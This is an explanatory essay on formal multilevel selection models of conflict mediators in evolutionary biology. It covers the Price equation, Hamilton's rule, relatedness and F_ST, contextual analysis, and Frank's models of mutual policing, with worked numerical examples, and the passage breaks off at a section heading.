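# Formal multilevel models of conflict mediators and fitness decoupling

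## What problem do these models address, and what must a reader know first?

A conflict mediator is a trait or gene that reduces competition among the members of a group, or reduces what a member can gain by competing. Evolutionary biologists study such mediators with multilevel selection models, which describe natural selection within and between groups at the same time. In the simplest case, the group is an animal's body and the members are its cells. Suppose that a mutation in one cell out of a thousand makes that cell and its descendants divide twice as fast as the other cells. The ratio of mutant to ordinary cells then doubles each time the ordinary cells divide, and after ten of those divisions the mutants make up about half of the body. The mutant line has outgrown all the others, but its growth may kill the body.

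Frank (2003) points out in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* that this success is odd, because cancer cells usually cannot infect another body and so die with their host. They spread anyway because selection among cells acts over many cell generations within one lifetime of the body. In other organisms, the cells that win this kind of competition do pass to the next generation. Cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* live singly while they feed. Later, about 100,000 of them gather and build a stalk with spores on top, and the stalk cells leave no descendants. Several research teams have found strains that put more than their share of cells into the spores. Such a strain gains ground whenever it gathers with other strains, at the expense of the cells that build the stalk.

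A trait that outcompetes others within a group can ruin the group. The models describe the conditions under which a trait that suppresses such traits can spread, even though it usually reduces its bearer's fitness.

### Genes, fitness and groups

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences some feature of an organism. Its position on the chromosome is its locus, and the alternative versions that can occur there are alleles. Fitness means reproductive success. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) defines it as the factor by which a lineage's share of the population changes from one generation to the next. A lineage that grows from 10 per cent of the population to 12 per cent has a fitness of 1.2. The average over the whole population is always 1.

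In these models, a group is a set of individuals whose behaviour affects one another's fitness. A cooperator gives up some of its own fitness to raise the group's output, while a defector benefits from that output without giving up any. Neither term implies intention, so a bacterium can be either.

These models rely on two statistical terms, variance and covariance. Variance measures how much individuals differ, and is the average of their squared distances from the average. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average, across individuals, of each one's distance from the average on one quantity multiplied by its distance on the other. In Gardner's account, selection is the covariance between a trait and fitness, so if individuals with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness, selection raises the trait's average. The Price equation writes the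 whole change in that average as this covariance plus a second term for differences between parents and their offspring. Biologists who study groups divide the covariance further into between-group and within-group parts.

### Relatedness and F_ST

Suppose a population has four cooperators, each scored 1, and four defectors, each scored 0, living in two groups of four. The average score is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, no matter who lives with whom. The grouping determines how much of that variance lies between the groups and how much lies within them.

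| Cooperators in each group | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | F_ST | Relatedness to the other three members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −1/3 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

F_ST, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of a trait's total variance that lies between groups. Sewall Wright introduced it in the early days of population genetics, and according to *Wright's Hierarchical F-Statistics* it has since had several meanings, including a measure of distance between populations and a probability of shared descent. The models of conflict mediators need only the variance share.

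In these models, relatedness, written r, is a statistical measure of how strongly carrying a gene predicts that one's group-mates carry it. Its most common cause is family ties. In the middle row of the table, the average cooperator lives in a group that is 62.5 per cent cooperators, and the average defector lives in one that is 37.5 per cent cooperators. The difference, 0.25, is r, and it equals F_ST. Biernaskie (2022), in *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops*, calls this "whole-group" relatedness because it counts the actor as a member of its own group.

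The association disappears when the actor is excluded, because on average half of the other three members are cooperators whether the actor cooperates or defects. The r of 0.25 comes entirely from each individual being a quarter of its own group. In general, if chance alone sorts individuals from a large population into groups of n, then r = 1/n, which is small in a group of a hundred and close to zero in a group of a million. The top row, where relatedness to the others is negative, shows groups more even in composition than chance would usually produce.

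### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that a helpful act that lowers the helper's own fitness spreads if rb > c, where b is the recipient's gain in fitness, c is the helper's loss and r is the relatedness between the two. For example, a bird might give up one chick of its own so that its full sister can raise three more. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so rb is 1.5, c is 1, and a gene for helping spreads. If the sister raises only one more chick, rb is 0.5 and the gene becomes rarer.

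The insect literature contains a condition that seems to contradict this one. In *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, Bourke (2023) gives the condition for a worker that stays in the nest to rear its mother's young as b > c. The arithmetic is the same, but b counts different relatives. The bird above gains nieces and nephews (relatedness 1/4) and loses offspring (relatedness 1/2). The worker also loses offspring, but it gains brothers and sisters with an average relatedness of 1/2, so one extra sibling makes up for one lost offspring.

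A third form of Hamilton's rule is more convenient for groups. A cooperator gives up C and adds B to its group, and all n members share B equally. If r is the actor's average relatedness to the whole group, including itself, cooperation spreads when rB > C. In random groups of four with C = 1, a contribution of B = 5 returns 1.25 to the cooperator, so cooperation spreads even among non-relatives. With B = 3 it returns 0.75, so cooperation fails unless r rises above 1/3.

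The group example is additive, meaning that each cooperator contributes the same amount whatever the others do. Van Veelen (2025) notes in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* that there is consensus that Hamilton's classical rule works in such cases. The disagreement is about non-additive cases. Defenders of full generality argue that the rule holds in any population because, once derived from the Price equation, it is an identity. Van Veelen accepts this but thinks it does little to resolve the dispute, because he can construct many rival rules that are also identities. If cooperation is beneficial only when the partner also cooperates, the fitted b and c change as cooperators become more common, so they no longer describe the effect of the act. Gardner concedes a related point, that the Price equation in his view defines selection and does not forecast it.

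### Transitions in individuality

Some groups have become so tightly knit that people no longer think of them as groups. An evolutionary transition in individuality, in the definition of Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, is a process in which lower-level units merge into a new and more complex unit, after which the former units can replicate only as parts of the whole. Their examples include:

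- multicellular organisms, which arose from single cells;
- eusocial insect colonies, such as those of ants, with a reproducing queen and workers that mostly do not reproduce, which arose from solitary insects;
- the eukaryotic cell, the kind that animals and plants have, which arose when an archaeon (a single-celled microbe) and a bacterium joined.

Cells and insects formed higher-level units by staying together after birth, so the members were kin, whereas the eukaryotic cell formed from unrelated partners. Many associations remain far from becoming such units. Bacteria in a biofilm, for instance, separate and settle again with new neighbours, so biofilms form no lineages for selection to act on. Wilmsen and Kost add that after a completed transition to a higher-level unit, fitness belongs to that unit and no longer to its parts. Biologists call this fitness decoupling.

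Biologists disagree about how much conflict stood in the way of these transitions. J. J. Boomsma has argued that there was almost none at the start. Cells in a young clone have a relatedness of 1 to each other. In a family whose mother and father mate for life, a daughter is as closely related to the siblings she might raise as to the offspring she might have. Bourke accepts this argument for cells but not for insects. A worker that mates with an outsider and replaces the queen loses nothing, since she is as closely related to her offspring (1/2) as to the siblings they replace. But the old queen gets grandchildren (1/4) instead of offspring (1/2), and the other workers get nieces and nephews instead of siblings. Bourke infers that early colonies had a conflict over succession that early bodies lacked. The objection has force because the equal relatedness in Boomsma's argument concerns only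 the choice between helping and leaving. In bodies, conflict arose later, when larger size meant more cell divisions and more mutations, some of them cancerous.

### Two routes to a cooperative group

If relatedness is high, members can do well by holding back. Frank's simplest model, which applies to shared resources such as a common pasture, gives each member a level of competitiveness, z. A member's share of the group's resources is its own z divided by the group's average, and the group's total output is 1 minus that average. A more competitive member therefore gets a larger share of a smaller total. Competitiveness evolves to z = 1 − r, where r is relatedness within the group. In a clone, z is 0 and no output is lost. In a group of four strangers, z is 0.75 and the group produces a quarter of what it could. Biernaskie applies the same model to crops, where a tall plant takes light from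 its neighbours, and treats the short cereals of the Green Revolution as the result of breeders selecting for restraint.

The other route is repression of competition, in which some members or some feature of the group's development keeps any member from taking more than a fair share. Herders on the pasture, for example, might stop one another from overgrazing. Inside cells, fair meiosis gives both chromosomes of a pair the same chance of entering an egg or sperm. A member that cannot outcompete its neighbours can have more descendants only if the whole group does better, whether or not the members are related.

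In Frank's model, costly policing spreads most easily where relatedness is low. Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing can improve the group only a little. Among strangers, the group does so badly that even costly policing can bring a net benefit. Reciprocity, where an individual helps those who have helped it, can also produce cooperation, but Frank leaves it aside because it mostly requires advanced cognition and often makes sense only between two parties.

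Frank traces the idea of repression through five biologists. Egbert Leigh used it in 1971 and 1977 to explain fair meiosis, comparing the genes to a parliament that stops a few members from profiting at the expense of the rest. Richard Alexander applied it to human societies in books published in 1979 and 1987, arguing that rules such as monogamy even out the chances of reproducing and so strengthen a society against its rivals. Leo Buss proposed in 1987 that animal bodies set aside their germ line, the cells that produce eggs and sperm, early in development to keep out rebellious cell lines. John Maynard Smith objected in 1988 that the cells of a body that starts from a single cell are so alike that self-restraint is enough, though he also stated the general principle most concisely. That same year, following related work by others, Francis Ratnieks worked out when insect workers should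 destroy one another's eggs. Frank added a mathematical model in 1995. In an interview printed in *Revisiting Frank 1995* (Reflections on Papers Past, 2019), he recalled the puzzle behind it. Kin selection could explain cohesion among near-clones, but cohesive groups sometimes formed from genetically mixed members too.

### Notation

The original papers use the same letters for different things. Frank uses n for the number of workers in a colony and for the number of the queen's mates, and d for the cost of competing in one model and the cost of cooperating in another. Hamilton's c is the cost of helping, while Frank's is the cost of policing. Biernaskie uses R for whole-group relatedness and G for a group's average trait. Below, each letter has one meaning. Relatedness, r, includes the actor unless it is given for two named relatives, such as 1/2 for full siblings.

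| Term or symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | Relatedness: how strongly carrying a gene predicts that one's group-mates carry it, counting the actor; 1/n in a random group |
| F_ST | The share of all variance in a trait that lies between groups |
| B, C | What a cooperator adds to its group, and what it pays |
| a, c | Policing: effort spent on blocking group-mates' competitive acts, and what that effort costs |
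| z, d | Competitiveness: effort spent on taking a larger share from group-mates, and what that effort costs |
| τ | Leveling: the fraction of payoff differences inside a group that sharing rules remove |
| n, G, M | Members per group, groups in the population, and migrants a group sends out in its lifetime |
| Modifier gene | A gene that affects fitness only by changing the expression, inheritance or selection of another trait |
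| Fitness decoupling | The claim that a group's fitness stops being the average of the fitness its members would have alone |
| Sanction | A penalty that a host or partner imposes on an associate that contributes too little |
| Second-order free rider | A member that cooperates but leaves the cost of enforcement to others |

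## How can one sum separate selection between groups from selection within them?

Two groups each have 100 members, with 80 cooperators in the high group and 20 in the low group. The rest are defectors. Fitness is the number of offspring, so its average need not be 1, and all offspring are the same type as their parents. Each member's fitness is 1 plus B times the share of cooperators in its group, minus C if it is a cooperator. With B = 1 and C = 0.2, a cooperator in the high group has a fitness of 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, and a defector there has 1.8. In the low group, a cooperator has 1.0 and a defector has 1.2.

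| Group | Cooperators | Defectors | Cooperators' offspring | Defectors' offspring | Share of cooperators, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 128 | 36 | 80% → 78.0% |
| Low | 20 | 80 | 20 | 96 | 20% → 17.2% |
| Both together | 100 | 100 | 148 | 132 | 50% → 52.9% |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises overall, because the high group leaves 164 offspring and the low group only 116. Counting offspring is enough to show this, but the multilevel Price equation also divides the overall change into a part due to the difference between the groups and a part due to competition within them.

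### The derivation

In *Selection and Covariance*, George Price (1970) derived the covariance form of selection for a single gene in a single population. He measured an individual's fitness by the number of successful gametes (eggs or sperm) it produces. He noted that the relation also holds outside genetics. If students' chances of passing a course depend on their IQ, and the course does not change their IQs, the same covariance gives the difference in average IQ between the students who start and those who finish. He added that group selection would need more complex mathematics, which he published in 1972.

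Let x be an individual's score (1 for a cooperator, 0 for a defector) and w its fitness. Let X and W be the averages of x and w in the individual's group. A bar marks an average over the whole population, Δ marks a change over one generation, and E is the average over groups, which for now are all the same size.

1. The population's new average score is the average of the groups' new scores, X + ΔX, each weighted by the group's fitness. So w̄ times the new average equals E(W·X) + E(W·ΔX).
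2. Subtract w̄·x̄ from both sides. The left side becomes w̄·Δx̄ and the right side becomes E(W·X) − w̄·x̄ + E(W·ΔX).
3. A covariance equals the average of the products minus the product of the averages, so E(W·X) − w̄·x̄ is Cov(W, X). This gives

   **w̄·Δx̄ = Cov(W, X) + E(W·ΔX)**

4. Steps 1 to 3 work just as well for the members of one group. For each group, W·ΔX is therefore the covariance between w and x among its own members, plus a term for offspring that differ from their parents. That extra term is zero here.

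In the example, the high group's score is 0.3 above average, and its fitness of 1.64 is 0.24 above the average of 1.4. The low group is equally far below both averages, so the between-group term is 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.072. Inside either group, a cooperator's fitness is 0.2 below a defector's and the variance of x is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the within-group term is −0.2 × 0.16 = −0.032. The two terms add up to 0.04. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.4 gives a rise of 0.029 in the share of cooperators, from 50 to 52.9 per cent, which matches the count. If groups differ in size, larger groups need proportionally more weight.

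Price worked down from groups to their members and assumed that nobody moves between groups. Lehtonen's derivation in *The Price equation and the unity of social evolution theory* starts from individuals and does not need that assumption. It splits each individual's fitness, w, into its group's average, W, and its deviation from that average, so that w = W + (w − W). The covariance between fitness and score, x, is then the sum of Cov(W, x) and Cov(w − W, x), which equal Price's two terms.

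The downward route also shows that selection at one level looks like faulty copying at the level above. Frank gives an example from yeast in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*. Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, carry their own small genomes, and in certain yeasts shortened copies replicate faster than full ones. They can take over a cell although they lower its fitness. Someone who tracked only cells would see daughters that failed to resemble their mothers, although the cause is selection among the mitochondrial genomes. The recursion can also continue past two levels. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) carries it down through groups, subgroups, individuals and their parts, and acknowledges that the expansion is a tautology at every step.

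### When cooperation spreads, and what a mediator can change

The fitness rule in the example makes a group's average fitness 1 + (B − C)·X. The between-group term is therefore (B − C) times the variance between groups. Inside a group, everyone receives the same benefit and only C separates cooperators from defectors, so the within-group term is −C times the variance within groups. Dividing both by the total variance turns the variances into F_ST and 1 − F_ST. Cooperators increase when

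**(B − C)·F_ST > C·(1 − F_ST)**

Here the variance between groups is 0.09 out of a total of 0.25, so F_ST is 0.36 and the condition is 0.288 > 0.128. Multiplying out the brackets reduces the condition to B·F_ST > C, which is the group form of Hamilton's rule with F_ST in place of r. In this example, F_ST must exceed 0.2. Lehtonen obtains the same split with whole-group relatedness in place of F_ST, so the between-group term can be nonzero even when group-mates are unrelated.

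A conflict mediator can act on three quantities in this condition. It can raise F_ST by making group-mates more alike, as happens when a body grows from a single cell. It can also reduce the fitness difference within groups, or increase the fitness difference between groups with many cooperators and groups with few. The table applies some simple mediators to the same population, assuming that the mediators themselves don't lower anyone's fitness.

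| Change to the example | Between-group term | Within-group term | Average fitness | Cooperators after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | −0.032 | 1.40 | 52.9% |
| Groups are 90% and 10% cooperators, so F_ST = 0.64 | 0.128 | −0.018 | 1.40 | 57.9% |
| Sharing halves fitness differences inside groups (τ = 0.5) | 0.072 | −0.016 | 1.40 | 54.0% |
| Every defector loses 0.1 | 0.081 | −0.016 | 1.35 | 54.8% |

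Sharing redistributes fitness within a group without changing the group's average, so it affects only the within-group term. A penalty on defectors affects both terms, because it reduces fitness four times as much in the low group, which has 80 defectors, as in the high group. Unlike sharing, it also lowers the population's average fitness.

These figures cover one generation. If the two original groups kept reproducing by the same rule and never exchanged members, cooperators would rise to just over 60 per cent of the population after five generations and then decline towards extinction. By the fifth generation the high group makes up about 86 per cent of the population, so little variation between groups remains, and the share of cooperators within that group has fallen every generation. Frank points out that the more rounds of selection take place within groups for each round between them,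 the more selection within groups dominates. How often groups break up and re-form therefore matters as much as F_ST at any one moment.

### The fast deer problem

Hamilton used the multilevel equation in a 1975 paper on human social behaviour, *Innate social aptitudes of man*. According to Discover's summary of the same title, he kept the algebra simple by assuming that individuals carry one copy of each gene and reproduce asexually. He saw the result as a "formal separation of levels of selection". Shelton and Michod (2020), in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, think separating the levels is less simple, and one of their cases concerns deer.

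Suppose that fast deer escape wolves more often and that a deer's fitness depends only on its own speed. Two herds have 100 deer each, with 80 per cent fast in one and 20 per cent in the other, and a fast deer has 0.2 more fitness than a slow one in either herd. The faster herd has higher average fitness, and the between-group term is 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018, where 0.09 is the variance between herds in the proportion of fast deer. The within-group term is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032, where 0.16 is the variance within each herd. The equation therefore assigns 36 per cent of the change to selection between groups, even though no deer's fitness is affected by its herdmates. If the same deer were regrouped so that each herd was half fast and half slow, the between-group term would fall to zero, although each deer's fitness would stay the same.

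Philosophers of biology call such collections pseudo-groups. George Williams had described the problem before Price published, calling it fortuitous group benefit. Frank responds that the theory works for essentially any way of drawing groups, although most ways have no biological meaning. That is right about the algebra, but biologists still have to decide which boundaries matter.

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson proposed that individuals form a group only if they affect one another's fitness, which excludes the deer herds. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, objects that under this criterion a tiny interaction can make group selection jump. Suppose each deer gains an extra benefit of 0.001 times the share of fast deer in its herd, perhaps because a fast herd is slightly harder to chase. The herds now qualify as groups, and selection between groups rises from zero to 0.0181. The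 new benefit accounts for only 0.0001 of that, and it is hard to see why so slight an interaction should turn the other 0.018 into group selection.

### Contextual analysis

Contextual analysis, which came to biology from the social sciences, avoids the jump. *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations* (Heisler and Damuth, 1987) presented it as a way to study selection when individuals live in different social settings. It fits the regression w = α + β₁x + β₂X, where w is an individual's fitness, x is its own score and X is its group's average score. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of the individual's score on its fitness when the group average is held constant, and β₂ is the effect of the group average when the individual's score is held constant. The total change is then β₁ times the total variance plus β₂ times the variance between groups.

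For the cooperators, β₁ is −0.2 and β₂ is 1. The individual part is −0.05 and the group part is 0.09, which again sum to 0.04. This split and Price's differ in where they count the fitness lost by cooperating. The high group has more cooperators and so loses more fitness this way, and Price's between-group term subtracts that loss. Contextual analysis counts the whole loss in the individual part.

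For the deer, β₂ is zero and the group part disappears, as it should. But contextual analysis has trouble with soft selection, in which individuals differ in fitness but groups do not. Suppose every group has room for the same number of offspring, and cooperators do worse than the defectors in their group. Fitness might then be 1 − 0.2x + 0.2X, which averages 1 in every group. A cooperator does better among cooperators because it competes with fewer defectors, so β₂ is positive and the group part is 0.018, even though all groups have the same average fitness. Okasha thinks it close to axiomatic that selection at a level requires differences in fitness at that level.

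| Case | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group part | Contextual: individual part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 0.072 | −0.032 | 0.090 | −0.050 | 0.040 |
| Fast deer | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Equal output from every group | 0 | −0.032 | 0.018 | −0.050 | −0.032 |
| Cooperators with complete sharing (τ = 1) | 0.072 | 0 | 0.072 | 0 | 0.072 |

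The neighbour approach replaces the group's average with the average of everyone except the individual itself. In a group of 100, a cooperator gets back a hundredth of the benefit it adds, so its net cost is 0.19 rather than 0.2. The same total of 0.04 now splits into 0.0875 from the neighbours' effect and −0.0475 from the individual's own. Lehtonen shows that this regression is identical to the one used in kin selection models that exclude the actor when calculating relatedness, and that contextual analysis matches the models that include it. This suggests that much of the old dispute between kin selection and group selection is about how to divide the same total.

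Okasha concluded that neither Price's split nor contextual analysis is clearly the formal separation that Hamilton wanted. Sober attributes the disagreement to two meanings of "group selection", either that groups differ in fitness or that an individual's fitness depends on the kind of group it lives in. The last row of the table, which matters most for conflict mediators, shows that the two methods agree exactly once sharing has removed every fitness difference within groups. They give different results when a mediator works only partly, as in most real groups. Shelton and Michod propose another standard of comparison, the fitness that a member would have if it lived alone.

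### What the equation explains

All these splits are calculated from a generation that has already reproduced. As Lehtonen says, Price's approach does not depend on the causes of fitness, so the numbers 0.072 and −0.032 are correct for the two groups whatever produced the offspring counts. The condition on B, C and F_ST also assumes that benefits are additive.

Van Veelen's criticism concerns that assumption. He simulated a trait whose effect on fitness rose with the square of the trait, with no linear effect, using 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values. The usual linear form of the Price equation gave the correct change in the trait's average, but it gave an estimate of 0.984 for the linear effect, when the true value was 0. A quadratic form gave estimates of 0.040 for the linear effect and 0.944 for the quadratic effect, whose true value was 1. Leaving out the necessary quadratic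 term made the linear coefficient meaningless, while including an unnecessary term in his other simulation did little harm.

The same thing can happen to the two groups if the benefit to each member is the square of the cooperators' share. A regression on groups with 80 and 20 per cent cooperators gives B = 1 and C = 0.2, as before. In groups with 60 and 0 per cent cooperators, it gives B = 0.6, though the biology has not changed. With B = 1, the two terms for the second population would sum to 0.048, but the true sum is 0.012. Van Veelen takes such a shift as a sign that the model is wrong.

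Lehtonen argues that general models of this kind are meant to organise more specific models, which make the assumptions needed for prediction. In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, Allen (2025) agrees with van Veelen that the costs and benefits in the linear regression are not very informative when effects are nonlinear. Allen adds that van Veelen's method does not predict the outcome of selection either, though its parameters describe the interaction better. A reviewer of van Veelen's paper for the journal *eLife* objected to the name "Generalized Price equation" because its basic form covers only cases that the original already covers. Van Veelen conceded the point for that form but kept the name for lack of a better one.

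Another reviewer doubted that field biologists could estimate the extra terms, since they seldom estimate even the three in Hamilton's rule. Van Veelen replied that the existing tests have a more serious problem. A 2014 review by Bourke covered 12 studies meant to test the rule, and by van Veelen's account all of them tested a version that no data could violate, because the costs and benefits came from regression. He wants biologists to ask which version of the rule fits which behaviour in which species. That seems a better question, though the reviewer is right that answering it takes far more data.

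Some recent work aims to infer causes from the Price equation. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) cites Jun Otsuka and Okasha, who gave the equation a causal reading using Judea Pearl's methods for reasoning about interventions. The paper argues from first principles that R. A. Fisher's older way of partitioning change can also support such counterfactual claims. A causal reading of the two groups would likewise depend on the claim that a defector moved from the low group to the high one would gain 0.6 in fitness. An experimenter could test this by moving some defectors and counting their offspring, but the covariances from the original generation would be correct whatever the result.

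## Why would a member of a group pay to police the others?

The examples in the tables above assumed that running the penalties and sharing rules lowered nobody's fitness. In a real group, policing usually lowers the fitness of those who do it. A herder who patrols the common pasture has less time for her own sheep, but the grass she saves also feeds the sheep of neighbours who don't patrol. Policing is therefore itself a form of cooperation, and within any one group the members who do less of it leave more offspring.

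Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, set out a model in which policing spreads even though it burdens those who do it. He was thinking of early life, when small replicating molecules had to combine into cells although parasites among them could take the benefits without contributing. He argued that self-restraint among relatives could not make such groups cooperative enough. Frank learned from correspondence that some readers found the paper confusing, so in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (1996) he explained the argument again more slowly.

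The model covers policing that makes the whole group more productive. It leaves out egg-eating by insect workers, which can spread by shifting reproduction towards closer relatives even if it doesn't make the colony more productive.

### Where competitiveness settles

The starting point is the pasture of the first section. A member's fitness is its share of the group's resources multiplied by the group's output:

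**w = (z/Z)·(1 − Z)**

Here z is a member's own competitiveness and Z is the average in its group. Suppose that everyone has the same z and one member raises its own slightly. Its group's average rises by r for each unit it adds, because it belongs to the group and its relatives tend to carry the same gene. Per unit, the member gains (1 − r)(1 − z)/z from taking a larger share of the group's output and loses r because that output shrinks. The gain and the loss are equal when z = 1 − r. More competitive members do better than others below that level and worse above it. Once z has settled there, no member has an advantage, so each member's fitness equals the group's output, 1 − z, which is r.

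Some readers objected that if everyone were almost perfectly restrained, the group's average competitiveness, Z, would be close to zero and a single competitor would have nearly infinite fitness. Frank replied that the competitor's own competitiveness, z, counts towards Z, so in a group of n its share can never exceed n times the average.

### When a rare policing gene spreads

Now let members also police. A member puts effort a into it and pays ca, and A is the group's average effort. The police divide a fraction A of the resources equally and leave the rest open to competition. Only the competition that escapes them damages the group's output:

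**w = [A − ca + (1 − A)·z/Z]·[1 − (1 − A)·Z]**

In a population without policing, with r = 0.4 and c = 0.2, competitiveness settles at 0.6 and everyone's fitness is 0.4. A rare mutation makes its bearers police with effort 0.1, which reduces their fitness by 2 per cent. The average effort in a bearer's group is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so policing suppresses 4 per cent of the competition and output rises from 0.4 to 0.424. The bearer's fitness is 98 per cent of that, about 0.416, which is higher than 0.4, so the gene spreads.

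The same mutation has a different fate at other levels of relatedness.

| Relatedness | Output without policing | Output with a rare policing member | Gain in output | Cost to the policing member | Does the gene spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.909 | 1% | 2% | No |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.424 | 6% | 2% | Yes |
| 0.01 (100 strangers) | 0.01 | 0.01099 | 9.9% | 2% | Yes |

The gain in output is a(1 − r) and the cost is ca. When the mutation has a small effect, policing spreads if c < 1 − r, or equivalently

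**r < 1 − c**

This matches the pattern described in the first section, where policing can recover the most among strangers and the least among close relatives. Whether policing spreads also depends on the size of the mutation. At r = 0.4, a mutation with a small effect spreads at any cost below 0.6, but one that produces full policing in a single step spreads only at a cost below 0.375.

A member that polices gets 0.416, less than the full 0.424 that its non-policing group-mates get. The policing gene still spreads because both figures are higher than the 0.4 that members of other groups get, and because its carriers live disproportionately in groups that have police.

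### The double standard

Members become more competitive as policing increases. For any fixed level of policing a, competitiveness settles at z = (1 − r)/[(1 − r)(1 − a) + r(1 − ca)]. With r = 0.4 and c = 0.2, z rises from 0.6 at a = 0 to about 0.91 at a = 0.5.

| Policing | Competitiveness | Group output | Member's fitness | Output if all policing stopped at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
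| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 1.55 | 0.85 | 0.69 | None |
| 1 | 1.875 | 1 | 0.8 | None |

Policing reduces a member's gain from competing and the damage its competing does in the same proportion, so the two effects cancel. But it also leaves the group with more resources to compete for, so each member benefits from competing harder. Frank suggests thinking of this extra effort as effort spent avoiding the police. Each member therefore helps to restrain the others while trying harder to avoid being policed, as a herder might report her neighbour's extra sheep and hide her own.

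In this model, if selection favors any policing, it favors complete policing. Once competitiveness has adjusted to a given level of policing, selection favors a little more under the same condition as before, r < 1 − c. Policing therefore increases until it is complete and fitness is 1 − c. That exceeds the original fitness, r, under the same condition, so in this model policing spreads only where it leaves everyone better off.

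But the group comes to depend on policing. In the example, once policing passes about 0.59, members are so competitive that their competition would use up all of the group's output if policing stopped. Frank compares them to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. If the group survived, competitiveness would fall back to 0.6 over many generations.

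### When competing has a cost

Frank accepted that the model is unrealistic in letting members raise their competitiveness to any level without losing vigour. He therefore made each unit of competitiveness, z, reduce a member's vigour by d, so that a member keeps 1 − ca − dz of its vigour. This changes the outcome a good deal. Solving his equations with c = 0.2 gives these values.

| Relatedness | Cost of competing (d) | Policing | Competitiveness | Member's fitness | Output if all policing stopped at once |
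|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.79 | 0.22 | None |

At r = 0.4, even a cost of 0.01 for competing keeps competitiveness well below 1. When policing is nearly complete, competing gains a member almost nothing and still has a cost, so members compete less. As the cost rises further, competitiveness falls and there is less to police, so policing falls too. Policing by itself therefore does not lead to the collapse in the fish comparison. When competing has a cost, collapse remains a danger mainly in groups of distant relatives or strangers, as in the last row, which are also the groups that policing can help most.

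### Why the strong do the policing

In his 1996 paper, Frank also asked who does the policing when some members have more resources than others. He assumed that these differences are environmental, not genetic, and that each member can adjust its behaviour to its resources. If the differences are not too large, everyone competes equally hard, and a member with above-average resources polices more than the average by its extra resources divided by c. When policing takes little from a member, c is small, so small differences in resources produce large differences in policing. For example, if c = 0.1 and half the group has 7.5 per cent more resources than the average while the other half has 7.5 per cent less, the better-off half does twice the average amount of policing and the other half does none.

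In Frank's model, a member's fitness is its remaining vigour multiplied by what the group produces. A stronger member therefore gains more from any improvement in the group, and it keeps spending vigour on policing until it has no more left than the others. All members end up with the same fitness. Frank concluded that well-endowed members take over social control but gain no advantage from it. When members differ more in vigour, he expected those below some cut-off to contribute nothing, but he had no proof.

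Timothy Clutton-Brock and Geoffrey Parker had reached a similar conclusion about dominant animals in 1995. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019) likewise report in their review, *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, that punishment among humans is particularly favoured in powerful individuals.

### Leaving the enforcement to others

The weaker half of that group are second-order free riders, who cooperate but do none of the policing. This free riding can arise in any group where the individuals who police bear the burden themselves and everyone shares the benefit. Punishing the free riders only recreates the problem at the next level, since someone must then bear the burden of punishing them.

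Policing is harder to explain when punishment brings no immediate benefit. In the models above, policing makes a group more productive at once, but driving out a cheat after the harm is done helps only later, if at all. Frank examined this case in 2003 with a two-period model of ostracism.

1. In the first period each member acts selfishly with probability z and otherwise cooperates. All members benefit in proportion to the average level of cooperation, and cooperators pay a cost d. In this model alone, d is the cost of cooperating.
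2. The cooperators can put effort a into expelling selfish members. This costs them more when there are more selfish members to expel.
3. In the second period the remaining members behave as they did before, and those expelled get nothing. K is the weight of second-period payoffs relative to first-period payoffs. If both periods count equally, K is 1.

Without policing, selfishness settles at 1 − r/[d(1 + r)], or at zero if that is negative. From there, policing begins to spread if

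**c < K(d − r)/(1 − d)**

When d = 0.5, K = 1 and r = 0.1, members act selfishly 82 per cent of the time, and policing spreads at any c below 0.8. When r rises to 0.4, selfishness falls to 43 per cent, and policing spreads only if c is below 0.2. A longer future raises K, and doubling K doubles the limit on c. But if r is as high as d, ostracism cannot begin even at c = 0, because all members act selfishly some of the time, and among close relatives the expelled members often carry the policing gene themselves.

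Individuals that police others recover the fitness they lose only by living in a better group later on. Frank says that this partly overcomes second-order free riding, which seems right, because free riders still have higher fitness within the group and the policing gene depends on competition between groups to make up the difference. Frank also assumes that individuals police independently. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) drops that assumption in its model of human groups.

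### Does relatedness help policing or hinder it?

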